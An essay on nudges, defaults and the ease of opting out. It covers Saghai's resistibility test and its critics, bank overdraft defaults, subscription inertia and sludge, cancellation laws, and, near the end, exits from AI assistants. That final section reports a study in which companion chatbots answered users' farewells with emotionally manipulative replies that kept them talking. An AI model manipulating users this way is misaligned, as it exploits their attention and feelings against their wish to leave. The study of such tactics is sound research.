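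Welch (2013) argues in *Shifting the concept of nudge* that Saghai's definition covers only the first of these. If so, nudges could not be examples of libertarian paternalism, which is supposed to help people get what they want. Saghai replies that an influence can facilitate what a person wants and still be easy to resist. This seems right, because the test concerns what she could do if she didn't want the thing. The employee who had been meaning to join could still leave easily if she changed her mind. Saghai adds that libertarian paternalism justifies only nudges that are for the benefit of the person nudged and have an aim she endorses, or would endorse if fully rational. If few nudges meet that standard, he thinks defenders of nudges need other arguments.

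He originally held that the test does not apply when an influence forms a preference. An indifferent person has no wish to resist, so it makes no sense to ask whether she could easily act on that wish. He concluded that such influences are not nudges, though they may not be substantially controlling either. In his reply, he conceded to Welch that they "may or may not be easily resistible".

The concession is sensible, since opting out can be easy even if nobody wants to do it. The harder problem is that the default may itself create the preference for staying, as it seems to have done for some employees at the Afghan phone company. Such an employee could opt out if she wanted to, but the default is part of the reason she doesn't want to. Her ability to opt out is then weak evidence that the default hasn't interfered with her choice.

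The economist Robert Sugden, quoted by Collins in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, discusses Thomas, a patient deciding about an operation. Whichever way someone nudges him, Thomas will be happy with his decision and think himself better off for it. Sugden points out that any nudge that changes his decision therefore makes him better off by his own judgement. For the same reason, Thomas could have an effortless opt-out from either decision and never use it.

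Saghai restricts the third case to preferences that can't be derived from what the person already wants or believes, so it doesn't cover everyone who hasn't thought about a question. The worker with the credit card debt has no opinion about pensions, but she wants to be out of debt, and if she saw the interest rates she could work out that she should leave the plan. The default therefore works against something she wants, and the test applies to it. A school leaver who has never thought about organ donation, and has no beliefs about death or the body that bear on it, is closer to having no preference. Saghai thinks it debatable how often influences on health fall under the third case.

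Sunstein and Thaler argue for defaults partly on the ground that people lack settled preferences. Where people do lack them, an easy opt-out does little to show that the default preserves freedom. A planner would have to defend the default on other grounds, such as its results, though Saghai doesn't conclude that it is wrong. Requiring a choice wouldn't entirely avoid the problem. If people construct their preferences when they face a choice, as Hausman says behavioural economists have found, the wording of the question may influence their answer.

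A planner can at least let people reconsider once they have had time to form a view. For example, a licensing office could ask drivers about organ donation again at each renewal. Saghai also thinks that certain choices about reproduction and the end of life deserve more protection than a nudge allows. If organ donation is one of them, even an easy opt-out may not be enough to justify a default.

### What a person has to notice

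Luc Bovens, from whom Schmidt took the standard of the watchful person, thinks Saghai applies his first condition too strictly. *Why couldn't I be nudged to dislike a Big Mac?* argues that viewers of the drug advertisement may miss the side effects but can easily see what the advertiser is doing, which is all the condition requires. Bovens makes the same point about an experiment in which researchers led people to believe, falsely, that they had loved asparagus as children. Participants could recognise the pressure, he argues, without knowing that the information was false. Saghai replies that the researchers designed the study to prevent this, by presenting their questionnaires as research on food preferences and personality. Saghai has the stronger argument about this experiment, though Bovens is more convincing about the advertisement.

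Bovens also rejects the second condition, because it concerns the outcome of an influence. He thinks a campaign could leave formerly violent parents unable to hit their children, even if they wanted to, without failing to respect their freedom. He suspects that respect for freedom depends instead on how people's inclinations change. Diners in a healthy cafeteria come to like the food partly by choosing it, whereas people who see subliminal images have no part in the change, even if the government announces the campaign and lists the images on a website. Automatic enrolment is somewhere between the two. An employee may get used to saving without ever choosing to, but she can see the effect on her pay and think about it.

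In *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, De Marco and Douglas (2023) argue that people need to notice even less. They distinguish three facts about a donor default: that registration is the default, that this makes people more likely to register, and that someone set it up for this purpose. Many writers assume that a nudge is easy to resist only if people can easily become aware of facts like the last two.

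Their counterexample is Jacob, whose boss has secretly told the cafeteria staff to put expensive, unhealthy snacks at eye level. Jacob has avoided such food for years because he wants an athletic body. He looks for something healthier and takes it, unaware that the display might affect anyone. An opponent could say that Jacob didn't resist the nudge, because he was never tempted. So De Marco and Douglas add Liliana, who is on a diet and does feel tempted. She reminds herself why she is dieting and doesn't take the snack. She doesn't know about the scheme either. They conclude that anyone who intentionally acts against what a nudge promotes has resisted it, and that this may be easy even if the nudge is not transparent.

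This argument is convincing for the tick-box. The driver has to know what will happen if she leaves the box blank, but she needn't know that defaults affect behaviour or that an official was counting on that effect. The argument is much less convincing for the letter. Jacob could avoid the snacks because he could see both kinds of food, but an employee who doesn't know she is in a pension plan can't intentionally leave it. For defaults, the first condition should probably be that a person can easily notice the default and learn what will happen if she does nothing. A planner can meet that requirement, and can check whether he has by asking people.

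De Marco and Douglas also suggest that openness could make a default harder to resist. An employer might explain that it enrols everyone to increase their savings, and employees might take this as a recommendation, or think the matter over and find that the plan suits them. But an employee persuaded by the explanation is still as able to leave as she was before, even though she no longer wants to. De Marco and Douglas treat the example as only a weak reason for doubt.

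Deception is a harder case for the test. According to Saghai's reply, Gerald Dworkin objected that a person can have a capacity without exercising it, and that a lie doesn't damage anyone's capacity to resist. Saghai accepts this but says that a lie may undermine the exercise of that capacity, and that whether it does in a given case is an empirical question. Suppose the employer's letter describes the pension deduction as part of the standard contract and doesn't mention that employees may refuse it. An alert employee who reads every word will still stay in the plan. She is also less likely to be on her guard than someone watching an advertisement, because people expect such a letter to be trustworthy. The default would fail the test even if she could leave the plan by sending a one-line email.

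### Average and individual resistance

How easily a person can resist an influence depends on the person. Mathematicians, for instance, are better than most people at resisting misleading statistics. For public policy, Saghai follows the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp and applies the test to the average person in the group concerned. A planner can't examine every driver or employee. If a default had to be easy for every one of them to resist, hardly any default for a large population would pass, because some people are always too ill or too busy.

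Using the average employee as the standard, however, has the odd consequence that a default can pass or fail depending on who else works at the company. Suppose a night-shift worker and most of her colleagues are too exhausted to deal with the pension letter, so the default fails the test. If the company then hires several hundred accountants, the average employee can leave easily and the default passes, but the night-shift worker is no freer than she was.

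An average is a reasonable way to judge whether a planner has taken enough care, but it can't establish the easy-exit claim that setting a default reduces no one's freedom. Saghai partly allows for this by holding health planners responsible for a policy's predictable effects on more vulnerable people. An employer could go further and apply the test separately to groups it knows about, such as night staff or people who struggle to read the company's language.

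### Effective defaults that are easy to resist

If people can resist a default without effort, it may seem strange that so many don't. Wertheimer, in *Should ‘nudge’ be salvaged?*, points out that if controlling influences proved better at promoting healthy behaviour, planners would have to trade effectiveness against freedom. Several writers cited by De Marco and Douglas, including Rebonato, treat a nudge's effectiveness as a sign that it is hard to resist, but De Marco and Douglas doubt that the relationship is so simple. In his reply, Saghai does not address the puzzle directly and says only that the degree of control is morally relevant but not decisive.

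The best answer is that a default can move many people with weak preferences, while people with strong ones leave it easily. Suppose that in each of two companies, half the employees want to be in the pension plan and half want to be out. In each half, the amounts people would pay to get their way are spread evenly from nothing to $100. In the first company, people act against a default only if getting their way is worth at least $40 to them. In the second, 40 per cent of employees ignore everything to do with pensions, however much they would care, and the rest always get what they want.

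| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| In the plan when it is the default | 70% | 70% |
| In the plan when they have to sign up | 30% | 30% |
| Leave, of those who would pay less than $40 to be out | 0% | 60% |
| Leave, of those who would pay $40 or more to be out | 100% | 60% |

The default effect is 40 points in both companies. In the first, everyone with a strong objection opts out, and nobody who stays in the default would have paid more than $40 to get out of it. In the second, four in ten of the strongest objectors stay in. A default can therefore have a large effect and still be easy to resist.

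Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, suggests that people may follow a rule of thumb of doing nothing when they lack the information for an informed choice. This could produce a case like the first company. Someone with a strong objection may think she already knows enough, or may have other reasons to choose anyway. But people can apply the rule only if they have noticed there is a decision to make, so it doesn't explain why someone leaves a letter unopened.

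Some evidence points towards the first company. *When in Doubt, Follow the Crowd?*, a study of nudges and unclear preferences, describes earlier experiments in which researchers rearranged cups of sugary drinks to encourage people to take the smallest. This had no additional effect on people with strong preferences. However, the researchers changed the cups' position, not a default. At the Afghan phone company, the default effect was smaller among employees with the largest match, but it didn't disappear.

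A better test would measure how strongly employees want to be in or out of a plan, then assign them a default at random. If the answer is right, nearly everyone with a strong preference against their assigned default should switch within a pay period or two, and the default effect should come almost entirely from people who hardly care. If this pattern doesn't hold among employees who are tired, poor or new to the job, the default fails Saghai's third condition for them. Researchers could run the experiment once with a tick-box for opting out and once with a required letter, which would probably stop more people with strong preferences from switching.

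The researchers would have to measure employees' preferences, not just what they stand to gain, because someone like the worker with the debt has formed no wish to leave. Asking about preferences beforehand might also prompt some employees to act, so the researchers would need a second group that they didn't ask. If people in that group opted out much less often, the question itself would have caused some of the opt-outs in the first group.

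## Who controls the cost of leaving

Whoever sets a default often also decides how easy it is to leave. An employer, for example, can make a pension default much easier to leave by asking about it on the form for bank details instead of in a letter. The person or company that sets the default may also profit from making it harder or easier to leave. A newspaper earns more if subscribers who have lost interest find it difficult to cancel, while a bank earns more if customers can easily give up a protection that limits what it may charge them.

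### A protection that banks made easy to leave

In 2010, American regulators stopped banks from charging customers for overdrawing at a cash machine or with a one-off debit card payment, unless the customers had agreed to the charges. By default, the bank declines the transaction and charges nothing. Customers opt out of this default by accepting overdraft coverage, although the banks and the regulations call this opting in. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) examines what happened after the rule was introduced.

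The fee for overdraft coverage was typically $27, so a customer who overdrew by $20 and repaid it a week later paid the equivalent of more than 7,000 per cent interest a year. At the banks studied by one regulator, the 14 per cent of customers who overdrew at least five times a year paid over 90 per cent of the fees. The Federal Reserve particularly wanted to protect these customers. It cited research on automatic pension enrolment and expected most of them to stay with the default. It required banks to get a customer's active agreement, to explain the fees in a separate notice, and to offer the same account terms to customers who stayed with the default.

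Many customers left anyway. Within a few months, one large bank reported that 53 per cent of customers who had overdrawn ten or more times a year had opted out, compared with 21 per cent of those who had overdrawn fewer than four times. A federal study of several large banks found that 45 per cent of heavy users had opted out, rising to 66 per cent at the banks with the most opt-outs. By 2012, more than half of new customers at some large banks were opting out.

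The banks had made leaving the default almost effortless. They sent out stamped cards with a box to tick, put a button on cash machine screens, and stationed staff beside the machines to recommend overdraft coverage. They telephoned frequent overdrafters at home. Staying became a nuisance. Customers who declined coverage kept getting offers, and some had to say again whether they wanted it before they could reach their accounts online. In one survey, almost half of the customers who had opted out of the default said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. In another, 60 per cent said they wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, but there was no such fee.

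The banks could also ask customers to agree before the rule took effect, which let them present opting out as keeping things as they were. One bank's advertisement began "Don't lose your ATM & Debit Card Overdraft Protection". People who judge gains and losses from their present position would normally be reluctant to leave a default, but here their reluctance to lose what they already had led them to opt out.

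Willis cites a 2012 survey that casts some doubt on one defense of the banks, that frequent overdrafters opted out of the default because they valued overdraft coverage most. Over three quarters of people who had recently overdrawn said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay $35. People can dislike a fee and still want the money when they are short of cash, so this isn't decisive. But more than half of those who had paid such a fee did not believe they had agreed to the coverage. Some may have forgotten ticking a box two years earlier, but others had probably left the default without deciding to, much as employees stay in a pension plan.

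The overdraft rule failed because its default was about as easy to leave as any default could be. An easy exit helps customers whom the default doesn't suit, but it also makes it easier for a company to move other customers out of a default that suits them. Willis concludes that a protective default is unlikely to hold when a company has a strong reason to oppose it and can reach the customers, the options are confusing, and the customers are unsure what they want. Pension enrolment mostly avoids this problem because employers, pension providers and most employees all tend to gain from it.

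To make a protective default hold, regulators may have to make leaving harder. The 21 days that older American workers get to consider waiving their legal claims serve this purpose, since it is usually the employer who wants the waiver. Willis discusses similar measures for consumers, such as requiring them to stay in the default for some time before leaving. She accepts that these measures would often restrict choice, which defaults are meant to preserve. Regulators could instead let customers leave instantly if they ask, but forbid banks from pressing them to leave. That seems better for freedom, but Willis expects the American constitution's protection of commercial speech to severely limit such rules.

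### Subscriptions that renew themselves

Subscription companies gain when customers stay. Usually nobody can tell how many subscribers still want what they are paying for, but how they respond when a payment card is replaced gives some indication. When a card expires or goes missing, the customer typically has to give the company new details, so doing nothing ends the subscription instead of continuing it.

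Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used records from a large American card network to follow about 635,000 subscriptions to ten popular services. About 2 per cent of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8 per cent in each of the two months around a card replacement. Subscribers did not seem to be switching to another card, since their spending on groceries and petrol soon returned to its earlier level.

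The researchers fitted a model in which subscribers consider whether to stay only in some months. The chance that a subscriber considered it in a given month averaged 18 per cent across the services. At that rate, someone who stops wanting a service keeps paying for another four or five months on average. Inattention raised the companies' revenue by 87 per cent on average, but by only 14 per cent for one service and by 230 per cent for another. Subscribers to that last service stayed for about fourteen months, and would have stayed for about four if they had reconsidered every month.

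A second model, in which people pay attention but dislike the effort of switching, fits the data nearly as well and gives an average increase of 120 per cent. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more, but they call their evidence circumstantial. The first model may also overstate the effect, because it assumes that everyone makes a considered decision when a card is replaced. Some people who want to keep a service may not get round to entering the new number. Of the accounts that stopped paying for at least two months, about a fifth eventually returned.

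Both models also take the original subscribers as given. If people expect to forget to cancel, some will never sign up, and the company may gain less than it seems to. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, tested this at a large European newspaper. In the summer of 2018, they randomly assigned trial offers to 1.4 million readers who had reached their free reading limit. Some trials became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, and others ended unless the reader renewed. The trials lasted two or four weeks and cost nothing or €0.99, and the prices after the trial were the same for everyone.

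Offering automatic renewal reduced the number of readers who subscribed during the trial period by 35 per cent. As expected, those who did sign up stayed longer but hardly used the newspaper's website. For several months after the trial, readers offered automatic renewal spent more days as subscribers than other readers, but after about a year the difference had reversed. Over the whole period, 23 per cent fewer of them had ever subscribed. The newspaper still earned slightly more from this group, about 2.5 cents per reader who saw an offer, but by the sixteenth month the difference was no longer statistically significant.

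Miller and colleagues estimate that a person prone to inertia has an 85 per cent chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription she no longer wants. At that rate, she pays for five to six unwanted months on average. They also estimate that between 83 and 92 per cent of such people know this about themselves. These estimates are based on one newspaper's readers, fewer than one in two hundred of whom subscribed. Still, the lower take-up is direct evidence that people avoid contracts they expect to have trouble leaving.

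This is encouraging for defenders of defaults because it suggests that people aren't helpless against their own inertia. But most of these readers protected themselves by not signing up. An employee whose company enrols her automatically doesn't get that choice, so knowing that she never returns forms is little use to her. The readers who accepted automatic renewal were also the least able to protect themselves, since people who didn't foresee their inertia were up to five times more common among them than among readers in general. A company may therefore lose the careful customers and still profit from the rest.

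### Sludge

Thaler and Sunstein use the word "sludge" for needless friction that makes an option harder to use. A company can add sludge at any step of leaving. It can leave a charge off the bill or describe it vaguely, so people don't notice it. It can hide the cancellation page, accept cancellations only by phone during office hours, or make callers listen to special offers. It can also ignore a request and keep charging, as Oberlin did after Friedman refused its ten-dollar fee.

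Amazon Prime became the best-known example. In a 2023 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, alleged that customers could join with one or two clicks but had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel. Amazon's staff had named the cancellation process Iliad, after Homer's long epic.

Even an obstacle as small as six clicks can be enough to stop someone from cancelling. Suppose the procrastinator who kept putting off a $20 effort pays $15 a month for a subscription, or about 50 cents a day. If the company makes cancelling take $3 worth of effort rather than $1, she may put it off every day for a year instead of cancelling at once.

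Some cancellation steps protect the customer and aren't sludge. A confirmation page can prevent accidents, and a password stops other people from cancelling a customer's account. A rough test is whether the company would accept the same step for people who want to buy. By that standard, a company that takes new customers online at midnight has no good reason to make them phone on a weekday to leave. The test doesn't work for defaults meant to protect people from the company, because a delay may be what the customer needs.

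A company can also benefit from inertia without obstructing anyone. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) models a trial's length mainly as a way to influence how attentive customers are. Even if cancelling takes a single click, a trial could be long enough for people to forget when it ends, and a ban on sludge would not prevent this.

### Whether governments will raise the cost

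Companies make leaving harder because they profit from doing so. Some critics expect governments to do the same for political reasons. The economist Glen Whitman made this argument in 2010, in an exchange that included Cato Unbound's *My Fears Affirmed*. He and Mario Rizzo fear that mild paternalism will lead to harsher paternalism by small steps. Sunstein and Thaler rank policies by how hard it is to opt out, with no sharp boundary between them. People tolerate small changes, and each change shifts their idea of what is moderate. A waiting period looks extreme next to an instant opt-out, but looks like a compromise once somebody has proposed a ban. Meanwhile, interest groups keep pushing for slightly more paternalism.

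Jonathan Klick, a law professor, was friendlier to Thaler in Cato Unbound's *Revealing Revealed Preferences*. He thinks Thaler's position is entirely reasonable if opting out costs almost nothing. But he points out that in practice most paternalistic policies have no costless opt-out. When one exists and many people use it, he says, policymakers are often tempted to close it. He cites the years leading up to Prohibition and more recent smoking bans.

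Thaler, also writing in Cato Unbound, replied that he and Sunstein want to preserve freedom of choice "at as low a cost as possible", and asked for evidence of the slippery slope. He noted that America had repealed Prohibition, and that smoking laws exist mainly to protect other people. Elsewhere he has described his ideal as one-click paternalism.

Whitman is right that the theory permits defaults that are hard to leave, since Sunstein and Thaler's continuum includes them. Thaler's preference for easy exits doesn't bind an official who prefers harder ones. But Whitman hasn't shown that defaults become harder to leave over time. Smoking and alcohol laws restricted people from early on, so they are weak evidence of what happens to a default that starts with an easy opt-out. To test his prediction, someone would have to follow such defaults for many years and record whether leaving them became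 harder.

Klick's claim about temptation is plausible but rests on similar examples. The overdraft rule is a better example, because so many customers opted out. Willis responded by calling for substantive regulation, which is the kind of impulse Klick describes, although her reason was that the banks had steered people out of the default.

Thaler's single click gives a clearer limit than a continuum does. An official who adds a form or a waiting period has obviously crossed it, and opponents can say so. But it would also rule out some of the measures that Thaler and Sunstein defended in 2003, such as a compulsory delay before a pension opt-out takes effect. The limit works well against a government that wants people to stay in the default, but less well when someone else wants them to leave, as with the banks, which offered something very close to a one-click exit.

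Thaler did not really answer Klick's practical question about how to keep an opt-out available once someone powerful would prefer to remove it. The law could specify how easy it must be to opt out, rather than leaving that decision to whoever set the default.

### Laws on cancelling

In October 2024, the FTC tried to require companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up, through a rule known as "click to cancel". The rule covered "negative options", in which a company treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. According to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026), it would have applied to all negative options in every medium and set requirements for disclosure and consent.

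On 8 July 2025, shortly before its main requirements were due to take effect, a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule. McDermott's *FTC seeks public input on revamp of Negative Option Rule* (2026) explains that the FTC had not carried out a preliminary analysis that the law required. The court objected to the procedure, so its ruling doesn't show that companies have a right to make cancelling difficult. The decision brought back a much narrower 1973 rule, which covers arrangements like book clubs, where the seller announces the next item and sends it unless the customer refuses.

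The FTC restarted its rulemaking on negative option plans in March 2026. In its official notice, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), it asks the public whether the old rule needs amending. The notice contains no draft of a new rule, and Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) points out that the agency also asks whether one is necessary. Comments were due by 13 April 2026. The agency reports more than 100,000 complaints about such plans over five years, according to Orrick's *FTC requests feedback on potential amendments to negative option rule* (2026). No federal rule currently requires cancelling to be as easy as joining.

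American companies must still comply with the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 statute that requires a simple way to stop recurring charges for online subscriptions. The FTC relied on it in its case against Amazon, which settled in September 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. The settlement shows that the FTC can enforce the older law against a very large company, but the case took more than two years and changed only one company's practices, whereas a rule would have set requirements for every company in advance.

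States and cities have gone further. New York State already requires cancelling to be as easy as signing up, and forbids companies from using special offers to delay a cancellation. New York City added its own rule on 1 October 2026. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Leaving New York, Never Easy, But Now A Little Easier* (2026) describes two main differences from the state law. Companies must let people who signed up in person, for example at a gym, cancel online, and a company that breaks the rule owes the customer everything it charged her after her first attempt to cancel. Companies can also be fined up to $3,500 per violation, according to Mondaq's *NYC's "Click To Cancel" Rule Is Now In Effect* (2026). The city expects the rule to save residents between $21.5 million and $162.5 million a year.

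Normally, a company that loses a cancellation request or delays answering it earns another month's payment. The refund removes that gain because the company has to return everything the customer has paid since she first tried to cancel. She also doesn't have to keep checking whether anyone has acted on her request.

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 is broader. It provides for regular reminders, cooling-off periods after trials and long renewals, and a right to leave online for anyone who joined online. The government planned to bring these provisions into force in spring 2026, then postponed them to autumn 2026 at the earliest. The European Union is further behind. The European Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act for the last quarter of the year. The act is meant to address manipulative design and difficult cancellation,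 among other things, but the European Parliament and the member states will have to agree on a text before it can take effect.

Most of these laws only make cancelling easier, so they do little for subscribers who never think about it. In *Discussion*, a comment on the study by Einav and colleagues, Strulov-Shlain writes that the right remedy depends on why people don't cancel. The British reminders address inattention more directly than a cancel button can.

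### Asking people to choose

Another way to limit the power of whoever sets a default is to have no default and require people to choose. In 2009, Carroll and colleagues published a study of an American company that required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its pension plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up on their own initiative. The researchers conclude that required choice works best when people tend to procrastinate and want very different things. If employees know little about finance, a good default may serve them better.

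Sunstein and Thaler object that requiring a choice coerces people who would rather not choose. The objection is fair when a form makes a tired employee compare twenty funds, but much weaker when one of the answers is "use the company's standard rate". If she ticks that box, the employer learns that she has decided to rely on the default, which it could never learn from her silence. She still has to answer a question, but that is a small imposition for something that may affect her pay for years.

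Requiring people to choose removes the default, but gives considerable power to whoever words the options. Many banks required new customers to choose for or against overdraft coverage when opening an account. Customers had to tick a box either way, so the protective default of no coverage lost the advantage of inertia. Banks listed coverage first, labelled "Yes", and no coverage second, labelled "No". New customers seem to have accepted coverage more often than existing ones. If the party wording the options has something to gain, a regulator should probably write the question.

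Reminders leave the default in place and require less of people. They had little effect at Roshan, the Afghan phone company, where employees faced a difficult calculation. They may work better for subscriptions, since most people know without calculating whether they still read a newspaper. Subscription reminders should state the price and date of the next payment and include a cancellation link.

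A customer's bank might write a better reminder than a company that hopes she won't respond, because the bank can see all her subscriptions and list them together. In a survey cited by Einav and colleagues, nearly 90 per cent of people underestimated what they spent on subscriptions each month, and the average person spent more than three times her first guess. A list that adds up to $90 is harder to ignore than a reminder about one $10 service, which may seem too trivial to act on.

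The strongest remedy is to let consent expire, so that a subscription ends unless the customer renews it. Einav and colleagues simulated a rule requiring subscribers to choose every six months whether to renew. The rule would remove 45 per cent of the extra revenue that companies earn from inattention, or 48 per cent if customers stay because switching takes effort. Some of that revenue would remain because a subscriber can lose interest the month after renewing and still pay until the next decision. These figures assume that companies would not change their prices and that the same people would sign up.

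Inertia still affects people when contracts expire by default, but it now causes some of them to lose services they want. How much this matters depends on whether they notice. A reader whose newspaper subscription lapses finds out the next time she tries to open an article and can renew immediately, but nothing similar alerts her to an unwanted renewal. For newspapers, an unwanted expiry is therefore usually less harmful than an unwanted renewal. House insurance is different, because a customer may not learn that her policy has lapsed until after a fire.

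Pensions are like insurance in this respect. An employee whose contributions stopped because she missed a letter would see a little more pay each month, and might not discover for decades what she had lost. It would be safer to ask her every year or two whether the plan still suits her, and to leave it running if she doesn't reply. But someone like the worker with the credit card debt would still be paying into the plan if she ignored the letter.

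## Leaving or switching off an AI assistant

People who use a conversational AI system such as ChatGPT can end a conversation, change a setting, move to another provider or stop using such systems altogether. Each of these takes little effort, but they differ in how much of the system's influence and the person's data they leave in place.

### Settings

According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the company trains its models on conversations from the Free, Plus and Pro plans unless users opt out. To do so, a user opens the account menu, then Settings, then Data controls, and turns off "Improve the model for everyone". She keeps her chat history. If only the act of opting out counts, it is easy and the user gives up little.

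OpenAI's default for business customers is the opposite: it does not train on content from its Business, Enterprise and Edu plans unless the organisation agrees. Organisations often pay people to read contract terms, while most individuals don't read them, so the protective default goes to the customers who need it less. It is hard to defend both defaults as what customers would choose on reflection, unless individuals care much less than companies about what happens to their conversations.

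The switch also doesn't cover voice conversations or some of the material that people give Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Both have separate controls. After opting out, which takes about six clicks, a user can make a whole conversation available for training with one click, by rating a reply thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI treats the rating as feedback that she has chosen to give, but she may think she is only rating one answer.

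The opt-out doesn't undo past use either. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises only that new conversations will stay out of training. Use for training is therefore avoidable but not reversible, and someone who finds the switch after a year has missed her chance to keep that year's conversations out. Other controls leave different things behind:

| What the user does | What it stops | What may remain |
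|---|---|---|
| Turns off training | Training on most new conversations | Her chat history, and models that have already learned from her chats |
| Turns off memory | Most use of remembered details in replies | Saved memories and old chats, until she deletes them |
| Starts a temporary chat | Training on that chat, and new memories from it | A copy for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a chat | Access to it in her history | Memories saved from it, and copies that OpenAI has separated from her account or must keep for security or legal reasons |

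Memory lets ChatGPT use details from earlier conversations. The technology site BGR reported in 2025 that saved memories were on by default everywhere except in the European Union. In April that year, OpenAI extended memory from particular saved details to all of a user's past conversations. People who had opted out of memory remained opted out, but those who had accepted the narrower version seem to have received the wider one without doing anything. OpenAI can change what a default covers after people have accepted it, just as an employer can raise the default pension contribution.

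According to OpenAI, turning memory off does not delete what ChatGPT has already saved, and if the user turns it on again, ChatGPT may form new memories from any chats still in her history. To remove everything, she has to delete the memories and the chats separately. In OpenAI's web browser, however, OpenAI says that deleting the browsing history also deletes the memories based on it. Requiring two separate deletions in ChatGPT therefore seems to be a design choice that OpenAI could change.

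OpenAI says that it does not sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers. This would still allow the company to use conversations itself to choose which advertisements to show. Where ChatGPT carries advertisements, users have separate controls over how OpenAI personalises them.

Finding these switches takes a minute or two, but deciding whether to use them is harder. One person's conversations make almost no difference to a model, and the user can't easily tell what harm, if any, comes from sharing them. Nothing in an ordinary chat prompts her to think about this, so leaving the switch on is weak evidence that she agrees to have her conversations used for training.

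A company can build an assistant into a search engine or an operating system without including a way to turn it off. People can then ignore the assistant's answers, but to get rid of them they have to switch to another search engine or computer. The company has removed the option of using the same product without the assistant, so the easy-exit claim doesn't apply, even if people can easily scroll past the answers.

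### Saying goodbye

Ending a conversation should be the easiest exit, since a user can close the window. Some people say goodbye first, especially after a long chat. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations in three sets of chatbot records. A farewell shows that the user is about to leave, and the chatbot can reply before she goes.

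The researchers tested how six companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. These apps offer conversation with an artificial character that acts as a friend, partner or source of support. In each test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote four messages to the character, and the researchers then sent a farewell from a prepared list and recorded the reply. They ran 200 tests per app and did not observe real customers at this stage. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example because it suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the character would suffer without her.

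| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The researchers' headline figure of 37 per cent excludes Flourish, a wellness app that sold no premium extras at the time. Across all six apps the share is 31 per cent. The other five earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so they gain when people stay longer. This doesn't prove that they designed the replies to keep people longer. On Character.ai, for instance, users create the characters, so a possessive goodbye may just be part of the character, though the company can still profit from it.

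To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye, to which it gave a randomly assigned reply. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When its reply described grabbing them by the arm, they stayed for 63 seconds. A prominent button for ending the conversation appeared after each reply.

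Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Curiosity partly explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while other replies made people angry enough to write back. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, and one offered to come back after eight that evening.

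An extra 82 seconds is a short delay, and the participants were paid to take part. If the trick worked every evening, it would take up more than eight hours a year, but most people would presumably learn to ignore it. It worked equally well after a five-minute conversation, so it doesn't seem to depend on a close relationship. It is unknown whether it works better on people who have talked to the same companion for months.

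Dissatisfied customers may not stop it either. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye and 74 after the reply about grabbing an arm. After the "one more thing" reply it was 43, even though people recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral one. The reply that kept people longest therefore did the company the least damage. A law against sludge wouldn't obviously cover it, because the company has added no form or extra click.

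### Losing a familiar model

Leaving can also be hard because the user would lose something she values. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for more than a year. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model as an option. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

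In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, and 28 per cent said that nothing else was equivalent. Only about 2 per cent of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives.

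These figures can't show how common such attachment is, because the people who posted had chosen to join a protest and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. They are better evidence of what the protesters thought they were losing. The protesters still had ChatGPT, and OpenAI had added controls for the warmth and tone of its replies, but many did not accept the newer models as a replacement.

OpenAI (2026) pointed out that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Since GPT-4o was no longer the default, these users had made an effort to use it and may have cared about it a great deal. Like a low opt-out rate, the figure counts the people who acted but does not measure how much each of them stood to lose.

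Attachment can make an AI assistant hard to leave, but it isn't obvious that this makes the user less free. Someone who moves to another city loses the company of her friends, and nobody thinks that her friends have made her less free. The same seems to be true of an assistant that is hard to leave only because it is good company. One difference is that the assistant's provider can earn subscription fees from users who stay because they would miss it, while friends don't usually make money this way.

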